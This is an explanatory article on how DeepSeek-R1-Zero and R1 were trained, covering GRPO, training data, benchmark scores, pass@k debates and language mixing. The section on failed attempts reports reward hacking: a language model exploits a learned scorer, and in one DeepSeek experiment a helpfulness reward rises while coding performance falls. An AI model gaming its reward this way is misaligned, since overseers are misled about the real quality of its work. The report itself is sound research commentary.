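The standard alternative, PPO, trains a second network, usually about as large as the language model, to predict the final reward from an unfinished response. GRPO omits this network, so it keeps two sets of weights in memory instead of three, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. However, GRPO usually needs many more responses to each question. DeepSeek also considered the predictions unreliable, because a model that reasons at length may later reverse what it has written.

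DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on mathematics problems, using a model with 16 billion parameters. With its usual setting of λ = 0.95, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO, but it nearly matched GRPO at λ = 1. As in TD-Gammon, a λ below 1 makes training rely partly on later predictions. This worked well in backgammon but seems to have hurt here.

There is also a theoretical argument for using the group average. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that GRPO is asymptotically equivalent to a method that uses the policy's true value function at every stage of training. The result holds in the limit of large samples, so it doesn't guarantee that 16 responses are enough.

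### Questions and answers that people supplied

DeepSeek lists four sets of reasoning questions, all in Chinese or English:

| Subject | Questions | Source | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Exams and competitions, from regional contests to international Olympiads | Match with a reference answer |
| Coding | 17,000 | Programming contests and bugs in real software | Hidden tests |
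| Science | 22,000 | Multiple-choice questions, mostly chemistry and biology | Match with the correct option |
| Logic | 15,000 | Puzzles from the web and computer-generated problems | Match with a reference answer |

The accompanying text gives 17,000 contest problems and another 8,000 bugs. The mathematics set leaves out proofs because a program could not easily check them.

Human solutions still helped to build some of these checks, although the model did not have to imitate them. For DeepSeek-R1, the researchers collected 7,655 problems from two programming-contest websites that do not publish their tests. An older DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate possible tests. The researchers then used correct submissions to remove invalid tests, and kept tests that exposed errors in incorrect submissions.

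A check on the final answer can also reward bad reasoning. A model that guesses at random on a four-option question will be right about four times in 16, as in the worked example above. Each lucky guess gets an advantage of +1.73, and training reinforces whatever reasoning came before it.

It isn't clear whether R1-Zero trained on exactly these questions. DeepSeek describes the four sets as its reasoning data and says it added general requests for R1, which implies that both models used the four sets. However, R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions each, or 332,800 in total, which DeepSeek counts as 1.6 passes through the data. That implies about 208,000 different questions, but the sets in the table total 80,000. R1-Zero may have used a larger collection, or the table may describe only R1's data.

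At first, outsiders knew even less about R1-Zero's training data. In April 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) said it came from "unknown sources". The peer-reviewed account by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, appeared in Nature that September. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the reviewers' comments led DeepSeek to add details about the kinds of data it had used. DeepSeek published the model's weights. The expanded paper also announces the release of the training questions, but gives their address as "xxx".

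### Scores and response length

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. It generated about 5.3 million responses during training, which took 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 processors. DeepSeek puts the cost at $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per processor-hour. That figure excludes training the base model.

DeepSeek tracked the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition in which every answer is a number. Accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. On MATH, another set of competition problems, accuracy on the hardest of five levels rose from about 55% to 90%, while accuracy on the easier levels soon reached 90–95% and stayed there.

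The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives the final AIME score as 71.0%, while the expanded version gives 77.9% and does not explain the change. Chance is an unlikely cause, since each score averages many responses to every problem. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, also rose, from 73.3% to 75.8%, but the MATH and coding scores stayed the same. The AIME score with majority voting is 86.7% in both versions.

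DeepSeek-V3 provides a comparison with more conventional training. It has the same base model, but DeepSeek gave it supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning:

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 77.9% |
| Chinese high-school mathematics olympiad, 2024 | 43.2% | 88.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1% | 75.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 36.2% | 50.0% |
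| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 1,134 | 1,444 |
| IF-Eval (following precise instructions) | 86.1% | 46.6% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 70.0% | 24.7% |

R1-Zero did much better than V3 on problems with checkable answers and much worse on general requests, which its reward didn't cover. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of worked solutions. DeepSeek built V3 as a general assistant that answers without long reasoning, so the two models also differed in their training tasks and the length of their answers. A fairer test would fine-tune the same base model on human solutions and then give it R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. The AlphaGo Zero experiments also lacked this kind of comparison.

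These were strong results for early 2025. OpenAI's o1-0912, an early reasoning model, had scored 74.4% on the same AIME problems, or 83.3% with majority voting. Leading models have since come close to solving every AIME problem, so the exam no longer separates the strongest ones. DeepSeek also used SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software. Epoch AI rated it "Flawed" in September 2026. Earlier that year, OpenAI had audited 138 of the benchmark's problems and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

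R1-Zero's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, as it began to recheck its work and try other approaches. DeepSeek did not reward length directly. It first limited responses to 32,768 tokens, and when it doubled the limit at step 8,200, both accuracy and average length jumped. A response that hit the limit before giving its answer couldn't earn the accuracy reward, so the old limit had probably discouraged long attempts that would have succeeded with more tokens.

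Some of the growth in response length may have come from the algorithm. The formula in *DeepSeekMath* divides each response's effect by its length. A wrong response with an advantage of −0.58 contributes −0.00058 per token if it has 1,000 tokens, but only −0.000058 if it has 10,000, so training discourages long wrong responses less than short ones. DeepSeek's later paper gives the formula without this division, so R1-Zero may not have been affected. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes an unbiased version, Dr. GRPO, which uses tokens more efficiently.

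### How R1-Zero differs from AlphaGo Zero

The two systems share part of a name and a reward that depends on the final result, but little else in their training was the same:

| | AlphaGo Zero (three-day run) | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Random | A base model pretrained on human text |
| Opponent | Its own best version | None |
| Problems | Positions from its own games | A fixed set of questions |
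| Search during training | 1,600 simulations per move | None |
| What the policy learns from | The search's move probabilities | Whether each response beat its group |
| Estimate of expected success | A value network | The average of 16 responses |
| Amount of practice | 4.9 million games | About 5.3 million responses |

The amounts of practice are surprisingly close, but R1-Zero did not have to spend any of it learning to write or do arithmetic.

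Unlike AlphaGo Zero, R1-Zero had no opponent that improved along with it, so its questions did not get harder as it improved. Once it solves a question 95% of the time, all 16 responses are correct in 44% of groups (0.95^16), and those groups provide no further training signal for accuracy. To keep improving, it needs harder questions from another source.

The lack of search makes the training signal cruder. AlphaGo Zero's training could favour a good move in a lost game, but GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage. If the model makes an algebra mistake and later corrects it, training reinforces both the mistake and the correction.

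In these respects, R1-Zero is closer to the original AlphaGo than to AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo's policy network also learned from human data before it began reinforcement learning without search, though that data was much narrower than a language model's. R1-Zero's success is evidence that reinforcement learning can take a model trained on human data well beyond its starting level without an intermediate stage of training on worked examples. It does not show whether a language model could learn to reason from random weights.

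### Failed attempts to score steps and search

DeepSeek tried a tree search like AlphaGo's. Its researchers prompted the model to divide its answers into marked reasoning steps, so that the search could explore different ways to continue from each one. A pretrained value model guided the search. The researchers then trained both the language model and the value model on the answers the search found, and repeated the process.

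The first obstacle was the number of possible continuations. DeepSeek-V3 chooses each token from a vocabulary of more than 100,000, hundreds of times the number of legal moves in a typical Go position. Two tokens ahead, there are already over ten billion possible continuations, although most would be nonsense. DeepSeek limited how far the search could expand from each point, but this sometimes left the model stuck with a mediocre approach.

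The second obstacle was the value model, which had to judge unfinished reasoning. This is harder than judging a Go position, because a promising start can end in an error and a bad one can recover. DeepSeek couldn't train a value model accurate enough for each round of search to improve the next. Search with a pretrained value model helped when the model answered questions, but it didn't produce the cycle of improvement that made AlphaGo Zero strong.

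DeepSeek also tried a process reward model, a network that scores each intermediate step, which should give more precise feedback than one score for the whole response. The researchers found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and harder still to decide whether it was correct. Automatic labels might be poor, and people could not label enough steps by hand. The reward model was good at ranking finished responses, but its benefits during training did not justify the extra computation.

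A learned scorer is also vulnerable to reward hacking, in which the language model learns to produce responses that score highly without being good. Large-scale training gives it millions of chances to do so. DeepSeek gave this risk as its reason for using only rules to reward R1-Zero. Retraining the scorer whenever the model learned a new way to exploit it would have taken more computation and complicated the process.

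DeepSeek later saw the problem in another experiment, in which it trained a model with a learned reward for helpfulness. The reward kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces problems fell. DeepSeek had more success using a language model to compare short answers with a known correct one. A model used this way has much less freedom in its scoring than one that judges answers without a reference.

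DeepSeek gives no scores for its tree-search and step-scoring experiments, and its researchers say the failed experiments do not show that either method can't work. The results show that two parts of AlphaGo Zero's method were difficult to transfer, but not whether a better value model or a different way of dividing up the reasoning would have helped.

### Which base models it works on

DeepSeek first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but neither made meaningful progress on AIME. As their responses grew longer, the models started to repeat themselves instead of reasoning better. Models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters improved substantially. DeepSeek concluded that the method needs a large enough base model, hard questions and a reliable way to check the answers.

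Size can't be the only requirement, because DeepSeek also succeeded with Qwen2-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics. After about 10,000 training steps, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the version that Qwen's developers had trained to follow instructions. Its specialisation may have let it solve enough problems at the start to make up for its small size.

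For a smaller model, imitating a stronger one worked better than learning by trial and error. DeepSeek trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 in both ways:

| Test | Reinforcement learning from the base model | Imitation of DeepSeek-R1's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The imitation run used about 800,000 examples, mostly reasoning that an R1 model had written and DeepSeek had filtered for correct answers. It gave much better results than reinforcement learning, which counts against any general claim that imitation holds reasoning models back. Imitation probably did better because the examples came from a larger model that had already found methods the smaller one could use but not easily discover.

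Researchers outside DeepSeek soon applied the same approach to public base models. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of them, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The ten included Llama and Mistral models because most earlier reproductions had used only the Qwen2.5 family. The models developed in noticeably different ways during training, so a result from one family may not hold for another. Zeng and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5's base models could follow instructions well and reflect on their own answers before any reinforcement learning.

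## How much human data DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without worked solutions, but the pretraining data for its base model contained a great many of them. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the pretraining data of DeepSeek-V3-Base as 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English. The text contained a lot of mathematics and code, so it included what DeepSeek calls "a significant volume of reasoning trace data".

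People did not write all of the base model's training data, because some of the web pages in it contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model may have picked up knowledge from those models indirectly, but says it did not add any machine-written text on purpose. The data stopped in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, so the OpenAI answers were probably ordinary chatbot replies, without long stretches of checking and backtracking.

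DeepSeek's experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B partly tested whether reinforcement learning works only on models that have already seen a reasoning model's output. Qwen's developers released that model in August 2024, before o1, so it can't have copied its methods from a reasoning model, yet it still improved a great deal through reinforcement learning. It could have learned those methods from textbooks and online discussions, where people also check and correct their work.

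The "Zero" in DeepSeek-R1-Zero is accurate in that DeepSeek used no worked solutions between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The pretraining text must have contained a very large number of them, though nobody has published a count. DeepSeek removed about six million mathematical texts from the pretraining data just because they overlapped with the test questions.

### How often the base model was already right

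R1-Zero could not learn from a question when all 16 of its attempts failed, so its starting accuracy mattered. Before reinforcement learning, the model got 15.6% of its attempts at AIME problems right. At that rate, 93% of groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one correct answer (1 − (1 − 0.156)^16). AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would be right about once in 1,000 attempts. Only 1.6% of its groups would contain a correct answer, and the reasoning before a lucky guess would be worthless.

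The 15.6% is an average, so the actual share of AIME groups with at least one success could be well below 93%. If the base model solved 30% of the problems about half the time and never solved the rest, its average would be about the same, but 70% of groups would contain no success.

Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed DeepSeek's paper for Nature, says in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that training can make the right answer the model's most likely guess if it is already among the top 15 or so.

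### The "aha moment"

DeepSeek claims that R1-Zero learned to reflect on its own work without being shown any examples of this. In the paper's best-known case, an intermediate version of the model is solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x when it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and goes back to the original equation.

To measure the change, three experts chose ten words that often signal reflection, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify". By the end of training, R1-Zero used these words five to seven times as often as at the start. "Wait" was rare at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

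Some of this increase may reflect longer responses. The list includes "but" and "however", which occur in any long argument, and "wait" became common around the time DeepSeek doubled the length limit.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* tested the claim more directly by giving DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 problems from MATH, using R1-Zero's template, and looking for self-reflection with a keyword search and a language model. The base model already reflected fairly often. In one response it wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again", which suggests that it had picked up the habit from conversations online. R1-Zero reflected more often, but its reflective responses were not necessarily more accurate. The accuracy comparison is hard to interpret because a model probably reflects more on problems it finds difficult.

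Other models can also correct themselves before any reinforcement learning. Researchers at the company Essential AI, in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), tested 40 partly trained versions of OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers publish their intermediate checkpoints. They gave each version a chain of thought that led to a wrong answer, added the word "Wait," and let the model continue. They did this on six sets of tasks, which made 240 combinations of model and task:

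| Source of the wrong reasoning | Combinations with at least one case of reflection |
|---|---|
| Another model, with deliberate errors | 231 of 240 |
| The model's own failed attempt | 154 of 240 |

A combination counted if it had at least one case, so the totals aren't evidence that reflection was common. The added "Wait," also prompted the models to look for a mistake. Versions with more pretraining recovered from the wrong reasoning more often, which is more informative because none of them had been rewarded for doing so.

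In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that a small base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, reflected unprompted in only 0.6% of its responses to MATH problems. When they gave it the beginning of a solution by a model trained on R1's outputs, cut off just before that model wrote "wait", it reflected 18.6% of the time. The model trained on R1's outputs reflected in almost every response, but it had learned to do so by imitation, so the experiment can't show how much reinforcement learning alone would have added.

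Reinforcement learning therefore made reflection more common in R1-Zero but did not create it. DeepSeek similarly concludes that pretrained models already have "substantial potential" for complex reasoning.

### Templates and the choice of base model

Most attempts to reproduce R1-Zero started from Qwen2.5 models, whose scores depend heavily on the text around the question. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* gives the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics tests, before any reinforcement learning:

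| Prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 38.2% |
| Qwen's own template | 26.5% |
| Four worked examples, then the question | 23.8% |
| R1-Zero's template | 0.0% |

Qwen's developers had included question-and-answer pairs in the pretraining data. The researchers suspect that the model therefore learned to answer questions given without a template, and that adding one interferes with this. If so, an experiment that starts with R1-Zero's template could show a 38-point gain merely from undoing that interference.

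DeepSeek-V3-Base, by contrast, was the least likely of the tested models to answer the question at all without a template, and R1-Zero's template helped. So R1-Zero's gains can't have come from recovering from a harmful template, though some of the early gains may have come from learning to use the format.

Llama models often improved less than Qwen models under the same reinforcement learning. Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, traced one such difference to behaviors the base models already had. Before reinforcement learning, their Qwen model often checked its work and backtracked, while their Llama model rarely did. After fine-tuning on examples of these behaviors, the Llama model improved much as Qwen had, even when the examples ended in wrong answers. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found that extra pretraining on mathematics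 also raised the level a Llama model could reach through reinforcement learning. In both cases, the model's earlier training data limited how much it could gain from reinforcement learning.

### Gains from random rewards

Some models improve even when the reward carries no information about the answer. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. With random rewards, Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, and Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. In other experiments, Qwen models improved when they were rewarded for wrong answers.

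Training with random rewards can favour whatever the model already does most. *Spurious Rewards* attributes this to the clip function. Each response is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one, so the changes should cancel out on average, but clipping can upset this balance. Suppose ε is 0.2. If a token starts with a probability of 10%, a positive advantage stops raising it once it reaches 12%, but a negative one can still push it back down. A token that starts at 90% would have its limit at 108%, which it can never reach. For Qwen2.5-Math, the favoured behaviour includes reasoning in the style of computer code, which works well on mathematics problems.

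*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that Qwen2.5's pretraining text contained the test questions. When given 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers then wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised. Training on these problems produced stable gains only when the rewards were correct.

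Memorised test questions may not be the whole explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) studied random rewards using training data that it argues did not overlap with Qwen's. It suggests that random rewards act mainly by changing how varied the model's outputs are. *Checking the Checkers* also cites evidence that the bias from clipping is too small to matter much and that random rewards also help some models outside the Qwen family. It considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

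*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used random rewards to train an OLMo 2 model on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Since there was no problem to solve in either case, the instruction itself must have affected which existing skills the training reinforced. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B behaved the same way.

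These studies are a good reason to distrust a Qwen model's gains on old benchmarks, but their experiments did not include training DeepSeek-V3-Base. DeepSeek filtered out pretraining text that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question or its solution, though it admits that paraphrased questions could have got through. Scores on newer tests are better evidence, because memorised questions can't explain them. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on the 2024 Chinese olympiad, which took place after the base model's data ended. The finished DeepSeek-R1 solved 75% of AIME 2025, not much less than its 79.8% on AIME 2024.

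### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the kind of training R1-Zero had, gives a model new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. They often test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. An ability that the base model rarely uses will show up when k is large.

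Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A 90% of the time but never solves B:

| | Pass@1 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer, yet it can solve fewer problems.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about nine percentage points more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. In one of the researchers' own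 training runs, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

Reinforcement learning usually makes a model's responses less varied, which could by itself lower pass@k. Yue and colleagues therefore raised the sampling temperature of a trained model until its outputs were as varied as the base model's. The trained model then did slightly better but still scored below the base model at large k.

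A base model can also solve problems by luck. A program that picked random whole numbers from 0 to 999 would get 64% of AIME problems right at least once in 1,024 attempts. To address this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On AIME 2024, the base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge, which is a very small sample. Their programming results showed the same pattern and are stronger evidence, because a wrong program is very unlikely to pass all the tests by chance. However, the programming experiments started from models that had already learned to follow instructions, whereas R1-Zero started from a base model.

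The researchers also asked whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions. They used perplexity, which for a response of T tokens is

exp( −(1/T) Σ_t log P(y_t) )

where P(y_t) is the probability that the base model gives to each token, given the question and the tokens before it. A perplexity of 2 means that the base model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The trained model's solutions had low perplexities, similar to those of the base model's most typical responses.

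This test can miss a rare but important step. If a 1,000-token solution depends on one token to which the base model gives a probability of 0.001, that token adds only 6.9/1,000 to the average negative log-probability and raises the perplexity by about 0.7%. The base model might almost never generate that solution, even if it gives nearly every other token a normal probability. Yue and colleagues also applied the test to only two problems.

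### Replies to the pass@k results

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) challenges how Yue and colleagues scored the mathematics problems. Its measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. By this measure, a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained with the DAPO algorithm did better than the base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues, who scored only the answers, had found that a base model eventually overtook its DAPO-trained 32-billion-parameter version as the number of attempts grew. Some of the base model's apparent successes may therefore have been lucky answers, although the new result depends on how accurately the checker judged the reasoning.

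Nvidia's *ProRL* (2025) raised a different objection, that earlier training runs had been too short. It reported that longer training on more varied tasks let a model solve some problems it had previously failed even after many attempts. But the model was a small one that had already learned from R1's outputs, so the result is not directly about base models.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model increasingly lost the ability to solve problems it could solve before. Total pass@256 can therefore fall even while the model learns to solve new problems. Training only on the hardest questions raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

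A model can fail a problem 256 times and still be able to solve it. A model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing all 256, and a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in another 256 without any training. Some of the newly solved problems may be ones the base model could already solve occasionally. The gains on whole benchmarks are harder to explain this way, because the researchers did not choose those problems based on the base model's failures.

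The problems that models lose the ability to solve during training tend to be ones they rarely solved before it. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found this pattern after sorting 3,000 questions by how often the base model answered them correctly. This fits how rarely a small group of attempts includes a success on such questions. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, more than 98% of 16-attempt groups contain no correct answer and so provide no evidence for the correct method, while training on easier questions keeps changing the same weights. The researchers reduced the damage by keeping the model close to its original behaviour on the questions it rarely solved.

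Two small 2026 studies reached opposite results on coverage, though both concluded that RLVR makes existing abilities more reliable. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. On a 30-question test, that drop would be a single question. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model through 13 training checkpoints, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take the high starting figure as proof that the model already had the knowledge it needed. But the base model could already solve nearly every problem on the test, which left little room for new abilities to appear.

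*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests that the two sides may be describing the same process. A long solution succeeds only if every step does, so the probabilities multiply. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a 50-step solution about once in 70,000 attempts, but if training raises that rate to 95%, it succeeds about once in 13. The model has only become more reliable at steps it already knew, but it can now solve a problem that it would almost certainly have failed to solve in 256 attempts before training.

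None of these studies ran the test on R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3-Base. The largest models in Yue and colleagues' main experiments had 32 billion parameters, less than a twentieth of R1-Zero's 671 billion. DeepSeek had found that the method worked much better with larger base models. A fair test would give R1-Zero and its base model hundreds of attempts at problems written after July 2024 and check their reasoning as well as their answers.

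Imitation, by contrast, extended what one small model could do. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's written solutions, and it solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. It had learned methods that were not in its pretraining and that reinforcement learning on its own attempts could not supply directly. Those methods came from R1, a much larger model, and the experiment does not show how many of them R1 had discovered and how many it had learned from people.

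## Readable reasoning: how it was lost and what restoring it cost

DeepSeek-R1-Zero solved far more problems than its base model, but people often found its reasoning hard to read, and it sometimes switched between Chinese and English within a single chain of thought. Nothing in its training discouraged this. For a question x with correct answer y, the expected accuracy reward is

Σ_z P(z|x) P(y|x,z)

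where the sum runs over every chain of thought z the model might write. A chain of thought affects the reward only through the chance that the right answer follows it. If an English chain and a mixed-language one each lead to the right answer 80% of the time, they earn the same reward. The format reward checked only the markers around the reasoning, and the penalty for moving away from the reference model was tiny.

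When the reward ignores language, chance alone can push the model towards mixing languages, because GRPO reinforces or discourages each response as a whole. Suppose eight of 16 responses mix languages, four of the 16 are correct, and three of those four happen to be mixed. Each correct response has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so the advantages of the mixed responses sum to 3 × 1.73 − 5 × 0.58 = +2.3, and those of the others to −2.3. The update makes mixing more likely, whether or not mixing helped the model answer correctly. Another group of responses may have the opposite effect, but no part of the reward steers the model back to one language.

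### Why Chinese and English

DeepSeek suggests that R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese because they made up most of its base model's training text. That would explain which languages appeared, but not why the model switched partway through a problem. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reasoning models mix languages more on harder problems and in science and mathematics, and most of all when the question is in neither English nor Chinese. The languages in the written reasoning also mirrored those in the models' internal representations, so a model may be switching to the language it already favours internally. The study did not trace the mixing back to training.

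Models trained without outcome-only rewards can also mix languages. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) studied s1, a model fine-tuned on English reasoning. When s1 answered questions in other languages, at least 92.5% of its sentences were entirely in English. Most of the rest quoted a phrase from the question in its original language, then reasoned about it in English. The researchers attribute this pattern to the fine-tuning examples.

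Mixing languages may even help a little. *x1* (2026) trained a model to choose the language it reasons in. On a multilingual version of AIME, responses that mixed languages more than the original model's had a net benefit of 0.85%, compared with 0.11% for those that mixed less. On easier problems the figures were 0.26% and 0.21%. These correlations are very small and don't show that mixing caused the benefit.

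### How DeepSeek made R1 readable

For DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable examples before any reinforcement learning. Much of the reasoning in these examples came from R1-Zero:

1. R1-Zero wrote several responses to each of thousands of questions.
2. Programs kept the responses with a correct answer and a readable format, and filtered out repetition and mixed languages.
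3. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational style.
4. DeepSeek-V3 used their versions as a guide for rewriting more. It also translated reasoning into the language of the question and added a short written solution, because R1-Zero's own summaries gave only the final answer.
5. People checked the results.

Human data thus returned to training, but mainly as a guide to style, and the annotators did not have to solve the problems. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have had potential beyond what people currently know how to do, which rewriting could remove.

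Reinforcement learning followed, with an added reward for keeping to one language. DeepSeek then used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, discarding outputs with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks, and fine-tuned the base model again on all of these examples. A second round of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps and included rewards for human preferences only in the last 400.

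By DeepSeek's accounting, this cost $82,000 for training and $10,000 for creating the fine-tuning data, on top of the $202,000 for R1-Zero. These figures cover only processor time, not the annotators' pay.

### The language reward

The language reward is the share of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words

A 1,000-word chain with 900 words in English earns 0.9 if English is the target. DeepSeek added this directly to the other rewards.

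GRPO can greatly amplify small differences in language. Suppose all 16 responses are correct, but eight are entirely in English and eight are 98% English. Their rewards differ only because of language, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Dividing by it gives the first eight an advantage of +1 and the others −1, the same as when half the responses are right and half are wrong. The model therefore gets a strong push towards one language on easy questions, while correctness still dominates on questions it sometimes fails.

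To measure how the reward for consistent language affected performance, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with and without it. The model had already learned from R1's readable examples. Without the reward, it gradually went back to mixing languages, but with the reward it stayed consistent. Its math results were about the same either way, and its coding results were slightly worse with the reward.

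Readable examples alone were therefore not enough to keep the reasoning in one language. The measured loss in performance from the language reward was small, but the experiment used a model about a hundredth the size of R1. It also tested only language consistency, and a model could fill its reasoning with meaningless English and still earn the full reward.

### What the stage scores can show

DeepSeek published scores for R1-Zero, the finished R1 and three intermediate models:

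| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1: readable examples | Dev2: first reinforcement learning | Dev3: second fine-tuning | R1: second reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| Chinese olympiad (CNMO 2024) | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 77.3% | 78.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
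| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |

Dev1 was the base model fine-tuned on a few thousand readable examples. It scored 59.0% on AIME, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero, but R1-Zero had been through 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning, so the gap doesn't show how much readable reasoning alone lowered the score. The base model had scored 15.6%, so the examples raised its score by more than 43 points. DeepSeek attributes Dev1's weaker reasoning to the small number of examples. Dev1 did better than R1-Zero on programming-contest problems but worse on two tests of real-world software engineering.

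The finished R1 scores higher than R1-Zero on AIME but 4.3 points lower on GPQA Diamond and 9.3 points lower on the Chinese olympiad. Part of this drop could be a lasting effect of making the reasoning readable. However, R1's training took about 41,000 processor-hours, compared with 101,000 for R1-Zero, and also had to cover general requests. Its first round of reinforcement learning limited responses to 32,768 tokens, while R1-Zero's limit doubled to 65,536 late in training. The GPQA gap is also uncertain, because the first version of DeepSeek's paper reported 73.3% for R1-Zero, which would reduce the gap to 1.8 points.

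DeepSeek reports no experiment that isolates how much performance was lost by making the reasoning readable. Such an experiment would fine-tune two copies of the base model, one on R1-Zero's original reasoning and the other on the rewritten version of the same responses, then train both with the same reinforcement learning.

### A voice chosen for users

R1's conversational manner was partly a product decision. R1-Zero usually wrote "we" or avoided the first person, though it said "I" in the "aha moment". R1 says "I" much more often because DeepSeek wrote its examples that way, having found that users consider such reasoning more intuitive and engaging. For general requests, DeepSeek also asked for short paragraphs and a natural tone without technical formatting. It wanted the reasoning to begin by considering who the user is and what they need, including unstated needs.

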